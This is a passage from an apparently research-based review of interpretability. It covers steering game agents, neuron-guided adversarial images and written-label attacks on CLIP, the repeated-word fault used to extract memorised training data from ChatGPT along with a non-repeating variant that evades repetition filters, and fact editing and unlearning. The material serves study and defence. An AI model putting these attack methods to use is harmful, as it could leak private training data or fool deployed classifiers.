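2. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a route runs into a wall, a negative value appears there. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form.
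4. If two routes compete for a box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest wins.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. In another test, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

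They also edited the path channels directly to change the agent's moves. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own movements, the success rate rose from 20.7 per cent with the probe to 53.2 per cent with the channels. The highest success rates, around 99 per cent, came from channels that hold the next move just before the network outputs it. Editing those is close to choosing the move for the agent, so it shows little about control over plans.

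Knowing the algorithm helped more with prediction. The algorithm doesn't compare the lengths of routes, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every move in training. The agent usually takes short routes because they join up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already planned. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. This was a single artificial level, but a tester who knew only the rules and rewards would have expected the agent to prefer short routes and had little reason to try it.

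### Larger puzzles

The original network's output layer limited it to levels of a fixed size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a simple readout based on their probes. Without further training, the network then solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions and 221 of 486 levels within the original size limit. It also solved long zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15, but failed on anything larger, however much extra time they gave it.

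The later study found that this happened because the activations that hold a plan fade as the plan grows longer. The network had only ever needed plans that fit a small board. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and another type of level up to 40 × 40. A larger increase was less reliable. With a multiplier of 1.4, a plan on a 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

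Here, knowing the mechanism did lead to a repair. The researchers saw that plans were fading and strengthened the weights that sustain them. Strengthening all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well. The researchers still had to find how much to strengthen them by trial and error. Much about the network remains unexplained, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another and why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

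The researchers also found the path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. Their findings from one network therefore applied, at least in outline, to others with the same design and task.

### An agent with several goals

The maze result may not apply to an agent with a different task. Researchers who followed up the maze study in 2026 trained a smaller network of a similar type on a game with up to three keys and a gem. The agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks, then reach the gem. They found no equivalent of the cheese channels. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, and sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either.

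The agent was still easy to redirect. In a test maze with no locks, it could go straight to any object, but it went for the blue key 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it went for the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75 per cent of runs. The researchers could not predict which number would lead to which object.

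They then found a partial explanation. Strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. Adding a constant makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the next target is a different key. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key.

The explanation did suggest a more predictable intervention. The researchers set the activations for three arms of a four-armed maze to zero, as if the agent had no reason to go there, and it went to the remaining arm in every test. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. The researchers could choose where the agent went, but they could send it to a particular object only if they knew where that object was.

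## When has knowing what a neuron or circuit does revealed an attack or a repair?

In the maze and Sokoban studies, researchers learned what a channel represented and then edited its activations. Researchers can also use such knowledge without editing the network, by designing an adversarial example, an input made to cause a mistake, that activates a particular neuron at the wrong moment. Designing one from a description of the network's internals tests how well that description predicts errors, because the designer has to say which change to the input will cause which error. The long carries that cause errors in an addition network were a modest case, since a tester could have found them with school arithmetic. Researchers who know why an error happens may also be able to repair it.

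### Misleading images from neuron descriptions

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied an image classifier that names the type of scene in a photograph. They looked at the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, which they call neurons, as most work on image classifiers does. For each neuron, they marked the parts of the pictures where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then searched for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered the same parts. The score for a description is:

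*area where neuron and description are both on ÷ area where either is on*

The best short description of one neuron was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Descriptions with a single concept scored 0.059 on average and those with up to ten scored 0.099, so the longer ones fit better, but still loosely. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that the method covers only a neuron's highest activations.

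The descriptions were still good enough to suggest some attacks. The neuron for water that isn't blue counted strongly towards the answer "swimming hole", so Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, and the answer changed to "grotto". Other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake. Another neuron counted towards "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", though only in the network they had studied. Mu and Andreas gave examples rather than a success rate, so it is unclear how often a description leads to an attack that works.

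They did the same with a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its activity made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The network wrongly gave that answer when a text about three women preparing a meal was followed by "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". But this weakness could be found without looking at neurons, because earlier researchers had counted words in the training data and shown that "nobody" is among those most closely tied to "contradiction".

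### Written labels and CLIP

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training brings an image's vector close to its caption's. To classify an image, a user compares its vector with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is closest.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons on CLIP's image side that respond to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, to the word "spider" and to Spider-Man. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. If writing alone can activate such a neuron, a written label might change how CLIP classifies an object. Handwritten labels on household objects often did change the classification.

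To measure this, Goh and colleagues printed a word in the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the intended wrong class. They found some of the words by looking through neurons and others by trying short class names one after another.

| Intended wrong class | Text on the picture | How they found the text | Success rate |
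|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Neurons | 36.4% |

The most successful attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* worked 97 per cent of the time, with text that changed only about 7 per cent of the pixels. Looking at neurons gave the team words that aren't class names, such as "meow", but class names also worked well. Finding the general weakness may not have required studying neurons. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images.

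### Generating the images automatically

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the search for misleading images. They calculated what each neuron adds to the output through the attention heads in later layers, because ablating a single neuron reveals little when many others encode the same concept and make up for the loss. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images, and it pushed the output in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP's text vectors lie in the same space, so a sum of a few words could describe that direction. The words for one neuron included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a kind of car, so the neuron might lead CLIP to confuse ships with cars.

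Their method for making, say, a picture of a ship that CLIP classifies as a truck has four steps:

1. Find the 100 neurons that contribute most to telling ships from trucks.
2. Score each of 30,000 common words by its weight in those neurons' descriptions, multiplied by how far each neuron pushes towards "truck", and keep the top 25.
3. Have a language model write scenes that contain a ship and some of these words, but nothing related to trucks.
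4. Have an image generator draw 100 pictures of the scenes, and remove by hand any that show a truck or lack a ship.

They ran this three times for each pair of classes and compared it with simpler ways of choosing the words. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP.

| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Neurons described by ablation | Words closest to the wrong class, no neurons | Full method |
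|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The full method fails most of the time, but it beats the alternatives in every row. The most informative comparison is with the column that uses no neurons, because it shows how much the neuron descriptions add to what anyone could learn from CLIP's output. The difference is large for dogs and deer but within the variation between runs for birds and frogs. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that developers could train CLIP on such pictures to make it more robust, but they did not try this.

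### Repairing the written-label fault

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that recognise written words in pictures. In the transformer version of CLIP, an extra position called the class token gathers information from the picture and supplies the output. Probes identified the written word from the class token with over 99 per cent accuracy at the last layer but did poorly in the early layers. Accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network, just after a few attention heads that concentrate on areas with writing.

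Hufe and colleagues ranked all the heads by the share of their attention that went to writing. Going down the list, they switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with false labels, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by 1 point. They blocked only what these heads send to the class token. Across five sizes of CLIP, they switched off at most 10.1 per cent of the heads. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with false labels rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy on those without labels fell by less than 1 point. They also repaired a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin cancer, where false labels had cut accuracy by up to 22 per cent.

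Defense-Prefix, which adds a trained token to CLIP's text input, allows a rare comparison with a repair that uses no knowledge of the mechanism. On three sets of photographs with real written labels, switching off the heads that read text gave accuracies of 71.0, 76.4 and 60.6 per cent, compared with 62.2, 71.8 and 82.8 per cent for Defense-Prefix. Switching off the heads needs no training, but it was more accurate on only two of the three sets.

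The repair also has gaps. Many systems that connect CLIP to a language model use information from the picture positions as well as the class token, so writing in the picture can still affect them through those positions. Hufe and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because nobody can optimise written labels with gradients, but an attacker could try many words, as Goh and colleagues did.

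### Why language models attend to the first token

When a picture contains no writing, the reading heads in CLIP put much of their attention on the class token. Something similar happens in language models. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. In many models, most of this attention goes to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that the sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, and another that the model stores information there for later.

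Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, used attention sinks to explain a strange fault. When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, the model often drifts into unrelated text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues had used this fault to make ChatGPT reveal passages it had memorised from its training data. Yona and colleagues noticed that repeated words received about as much attention as the first token normally does, so they worked out how the first token comes to attract it. In LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, this happens in two stages:

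1. **Marking.** The heads in the first attention layer put most of their weight on tokens different from the current one. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token has to attend to itself. This gives it a distinctive representation, and a single neuron in the next MLP layer separates first tokens from all others.
2. **Amplifying.** In an early MLP layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. Heads in later layers then attend to it strongly.

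To find the sink neurons, the team ranked neurons by how much they added to the residual stream at the first token, then ablated the top candidates. Ablating them shrank the large values both at the first token and at repeated words, so the same neurons were responsible for both. The team also found sink neurons in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

### Why repetition sets off the fault

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the content it copies from each position. If every position holds the same token, that average is the same as if the token had attended only to itself. The first layer therefore produces the same output for a word in a long run of repeats as for that word alone at the start of a text.

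Other text before the repeated word makes a difference at first, but this fades. Suppose that attention is spread evenly and ten other tokens come first. After ten repetitions, those tokens make up half of the average, and after 990 they make up 1 per cent. Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a model with one layer, the difference between the attention output for the last repetition and for the same token on its own is at most:

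*2rke^δ ÷ n*

Here *k* is the number of tokens before the repetitions, *n* is the number of repetitions, *r* is the size of the largest vector a head can copy, and *δ* is a constant that limits how uneven the attention can be. Only *n* changes as the repetitions continue, so the difference shrinks towards zero. They extended the result to models with many layers.

Once the difference is small enough, the first layer marks the repeated words as first tokens, the sink neurons amplify them, and later heads attend to many false sinks. This took hundreds or thousands of repetitions, depending on the model. Some words never created sinks in LLaMA-2, which the account doesn't explain.

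### Inputs that don't repeat anything

The marking stage also suggested a new attack. In LLaMA-2, a single head can mark many tokens, and different heads mark different groups. Yona and colleagues reasoned that different tokens from the same group might disrupt the head that marks them, just as copies of one token do. They built short inputs from such tokens without repeating any, and the tokens received much larger values than ordinary tokens do.

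Blocking requests with long repetitions would therefore stop the original attack but not this one. Someone who had seen only the outward behaviour would have had little reason to try these inputs, because the tokens in a group have no obvious meaning in common.

The danger of the new attack is less clear. Yona and colleagues showed that it produces the internal signs of the fault, but did not measure how often it makes a model reveal training data. Such leaks are hard to confirm. In their main example, which used repetition, a model wrote a passage about 3D printing that resembled a web page in its training data but did not copy it. A model could probably write such a passage without having memorised anything. They also could not explain how false sinks lead to leaks. The marking behaviour they described was specific to LLaMA-2, so other models may not have the same groups of tokens.

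### Holding one neuron at its normal value

Yona and colleagues repaired the fault at the amplifying stage. While the model processes a prompt, their patch records the sink neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses this value at every later position, including those of new tokens the model generates. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one. The patch should work whether or not an input repeats anything, because both attacks rely on the same neuron.

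They tested the patched models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

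Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is reasonable for the LLaMA models, apart from the drop of 1.83 points, but Mistral got slightly worse on all five benchmarks, which may be a small but real decline. They give examples of the patch stopping the drift into unrelated text, but no success rate. The patch also cannot remove the deeper problem in their proof, that a transformer gradually loses the ability to tell how many times a word has appeared.

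The repair required less understanding than the new attack. The team had to know how the first layer recognises a first token to design the attack, but for the repair they needed to know only which neuron produces the large values and what its normal value is. They could have learned both facts by ranking and ablating neurons, without working out the marking stage.

Later studies mostly support the two-stage account. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the first token triggers very large activations in nearly all the models it examined, whatever the token is. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layer transforms it the same way in every prompt. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks, by attending mainly to themselves. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) likewise attributes sinks to tokens that attend to themselves and take in little from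 others, rather than to position encoding.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created sinks at positions they chose, either by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by amplifying the token's representation. This is better evidence than ablation alone because it shows that the proposed causes are enough to produce a sink. However, removing sinks altogether might be a mistake. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that they carry useful signals and reports that making the first token's representation less rigid improved performance.

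### Could gradient search have found the same things?

Attackers don't need to know what any neuron does to fool a network. The standard method is gradient search. A program starts with an ordinary picture and uses the network's parameters to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score of the wrong class. It then changes all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats both steps until the network's answer changes.

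Gradient search can also override attacks based on neurons. *Pixels still beat text* describes a picture of a dog that CLIP classifies as a bird when it has a sticker with the word "bird" on it. A small, targeted change to the pixels then makes CLIP classify it as a frog. Writing the correct label on a picture of a bird doesn't protect it from such changes either. An attack that produces a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that anyone needed to understand the network to create it.

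Yona and colleagues learned three things from the mechanism that a successful gradient search alone would not have shown. The first is which inputs cause the fault. A search finds individual inputs that work but not what they have in common, whereas the marking stage explains why both long repetitions and certain mixtures of tokens can work. The second is why blocking repetition isn't enough. A tester might discover that such a filter fails without knowing what else to block. The third is where to make a repair. Without knowing the mechanism, a developer would typically collect inputs that cause the fault and train the model further on them, which can change parameters throughout the network and may miss inputs that nobody collected.

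Yona and colleagues did not compare their patch with further training, so they have not shown that it works better. Nasr and colleagues had already found the original fault without looking inside the model. Now that researchers know which neuron to watch, they could run a gradient search for any input that activates it after the first token, including kinds of input that the account of the marking stage doesn't predict.

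## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Yona and colleagues stopped the repeated-word fault by finding one neuron and holding it at its normal value. Other researchers have similarly looked for the place where a language model stores a fact, then edited the parameters there. Developers could use such edits to correct errors, update old information or delete private or dangerous knowledge. The edits often work, but the best-known method of locating facts gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Researchers disagree about whether a better method would help more.

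### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
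3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one position and layer they put back the activation from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the difference that the restored activation makes:

*effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)*

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this prompt and found that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They divide the rise in probability from restoring an activation by this drop of 0.922, which gives the usual patching score. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the score would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922, or 0.5.

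Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations had the largest effects in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring a single activation in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLP layers, which brought back up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

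The team concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second half of an MLP layer, a matrix *W*, as a memory. The layer's neuron activations for "Space Needle" are a key *k*, and multiplying by *W* gives a value *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

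1. Find the key *k\**. The program runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token.
2. Find a new value *v\**. A gradient search looks for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also tries to keep the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" the same, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
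3. Change the matrix so that the key now gives the new value:

*new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)*

The team estimated the matrix *C* from Wikipedia text. It records which keys are common, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

A small example shows why such an edit can affect other subjects. Suppose *C* makes no difference and each key has only two numbers. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) gets none of the change, but a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 per cent of it.

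Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements. The table shows results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The third shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

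| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Changes made by fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, either spread to other subjects or failed to carry over to new wording. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but its edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

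The team also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and the edits carried over to new wording best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they compared averages, and tracing effects and edit success could both peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing a particular fact gave no clue about where to edit it.

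### Checking one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues made that comparison for 652 individual CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model. MEMIT, a later method by Meng and others, spreads an edit over several early to middle layers. Yet the traces of many facts were strongest elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit has to reach the place where the model stores a fact, edits at the usual layers should fail more often for those facts.

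They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

*rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)*

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues pooled the results from all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent.

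The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation mainly because edits to the last layer fail. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little on measures where scores varied more. For reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3 per cent. When the researchers averaged the scores for the original prompt, reworded prompts and similar subjects, the figure rose from 62.0 to 62.9 per cent, and at most layers a stronger tracing effect went with a slightly worse edit.

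The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. They looked separately at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, because a fact with traces spread over many layers might seem easy to edit anywhere. Tracing was no better at showing where to edit these 74 facts.

### Would another kind of edit fit the trace better?

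Deleting or strengthening a fact might depend on where it is stored, even if replacing it does not. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five neighbouring layers. The last column shows how much the share of variation explained rose when the tracing effect was added to the choice of layer, as a range across the four methods.

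| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Give a chosen false answer | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 0 to 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0 to 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0 to 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 0.3 to 3.2 |

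Fact forcing gave the strongest link. It is the variant most like causal tracing, with the same noisy input and the same goal of recovering the true answer. But the largest rise was only from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent, with five-layer fine-tuning, and the task has little practical use. The researchers compared the variants and found that the noisy input was responsible for the link.

### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

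Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. If GPT-J adds most of its information about Seattle in layers 16 to 20, an edit to layer 6 could still add "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh it. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so the finding by Hase and colleagues counts against using traces to choose a layer more than it counts against Meng and colleagues' account of how models recall facts. The explanation is incomplete. Later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer, so it is odd that where a fact enters the stream matters so little.

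The other explanation is that tracing and editing are different problems. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs on a prompt. Editing requires finding parameters that can be changed to make the model give a new answer, and those can be anywhere with enough influence on the output.

Tracing did help with the design of ROME in other ways. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other positions. It also pointed to the MLP layers, which later experiments confirmed are better to edit than attention. Hase and colleagues note that the evidence about token position again comes from averages, not individual facts. So a rough, general account of how models recall facts was useful for designing an editor, but tracing where each fact is stored added almost nothing.

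### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem lay with causal tracing, not with localisation in general. They argued that methods which measure only the effect on the output tend to find the components that extract and format an answer, rather than the earlier ones that add the knowledge to the residual stream. If an edit changes only the extraction, the model may still give the old fact when asked in a different way.

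They therefore looked for the MLP layers that perform the lookup in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Using 1,567 athletes from three sports, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they chose the MLPs in that range. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so for its facts they first found the components that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that feed information to those components.

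The team made the edits with ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the chosen components. The training rewarded the new answers, correct answers about other facts, and good predictions on general text. In one experiment, the team tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player in the set. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching.

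| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

After the team trained the components that attribution patching had chosen, the model never answered the original prompt with basketball, but it chose basketball 77 per cent of the time when the question was multiple choice. Training the lookup layers removed the answer in both formats. In a related experiment, the team edited the model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over substantially to multiple choice, where their accuracy was more than 40 per cent above that of the other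 methods.

Guo and colleagues also tried to restore the old knowledge. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts when the team had edited components chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent when it had edited the lookup layers. In models edited by output-based methods, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. The probe test somewhat favours the lookup layers, since the team had used the same kind of probe to choose them.

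### Better understanding, or a harder test?

On the original prompts, editing worked about equally well for nearly all the choices of components that Guo and colleagues tested, much as ROME had worked at almost every layer for Hase and colleagues. Large differences appeared only with multiple-choice questions and retraining. The earlier test was therefore so easy that it could not distinguish thorough edits from shallow ones. This matters most for fact erasure, where Hase and colleagues measured whether the true answer became less likely. An edit can make the true answer less likely while leaving the knowledge recoverable from the model.

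Causal tracing looks no better in a harder test, however. In the basketball experiment, choosing components with it was much worse than training the whole model. Most of the lookup layers' advantage over causal tracing disappears when they are compared with no localisation (11.0 per cent against 19.6 per cent). Their advantage was larger for individual athletes in the multiple-choice test, but in the retraining test the whole model, all MLPs and even random components came fairly close to them. The team learned little about CounterFact from retraining, because no method recovered more than 7 per cent of those facts.

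A better account of the mechanism seems to have given somewhat better control. But Guo and colleagues chose layers for a whole set of facts, so they did not test whether knowing where a model stores one particular fact helps anyone edit that fact, which is the test that causal tracing had failed.

### Facts with a known location

Researchers normally have no independent way of checking where a model stores something. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, phone numbers, birthplaces and driving licences of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible parameters. When a model trained on a person's details, only the parameters assigned to that person's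 group could change.

They then applied three existing methods for making a model forget and checked which parameters each had altered. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen parameter from the storage area shows more sign of the method's changes than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SimNPO, the best of the three, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. It made the model forget nearly as well as a method that was given the true location, so most of its changes had the desired effect from outside the storage area. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can change the answer without changing the place where the model stores it.

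The method given the location applied a very simple training rule only to the right parameters and scored 0.915. It kept more of the other people's details intact, and it held up best when the researchers trained the models on more personal details and then asked for each forgotten email address up to 200 times. SimNPO was just as resistant for numerical details.

This is the clearest evidence that location can matter for removing knowledge, but the setting is artificial. The experiment deliberately kept the details to forget and the details to retain in separate parameters, which makes it easier to remove one set without damaging the other. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training may not separate facts this neatly, and suggest that developers confine sensitive data to chosen parameters during training. Developers who did that would know where the data was stored without having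 to search for it.

How much a fact's representation overlaps with those of other knowledge could also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning methods to different models, using the same data. With all three methods, unlearning the target did less damage to other knowledge in models whose representations were more separate.

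### Do edits survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and this can undo the edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. In one of the worst cases, fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning questions lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 from 93 to 50 per cent. Those edits were made with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to leave existing knowledge untouched. Fine-tuning had almost no effect in other cases, such as 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, where full fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent.

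Further training also erases edited facts more easily than facts a model learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL. Editing reduced the share of original facts the model got right from 100 to about 80 per cent, a considerable off-target effect. Further training then left that share roughly unchanged, but the model lost many of the edited facts.

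The person making an edit knows which layers it changed, so one way to protect it is to freeze those layers during later training. The evidence on this is mixed. Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and then fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time. The model lost the most edits when those five were centred on layer 10. In another test, they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, and the model kept edited facts as well as original ones.

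Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for AlphaEdit in Llama 2. After 1,000 edits, the success rate was 100 per cent. Fine-tuning all layers lowered it to 91 per cent, fine-tuning only the unedited layers lowered it to 60 per cent, and fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 58 per cent. They suggest that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, and that this disrupts an edit that depends on several layers working together. The two studies used different models and editing methods, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, knowing exactly where an edit is doesn't guarantee that freezing those parameters will preserve it.

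### Does the model use the new fact?

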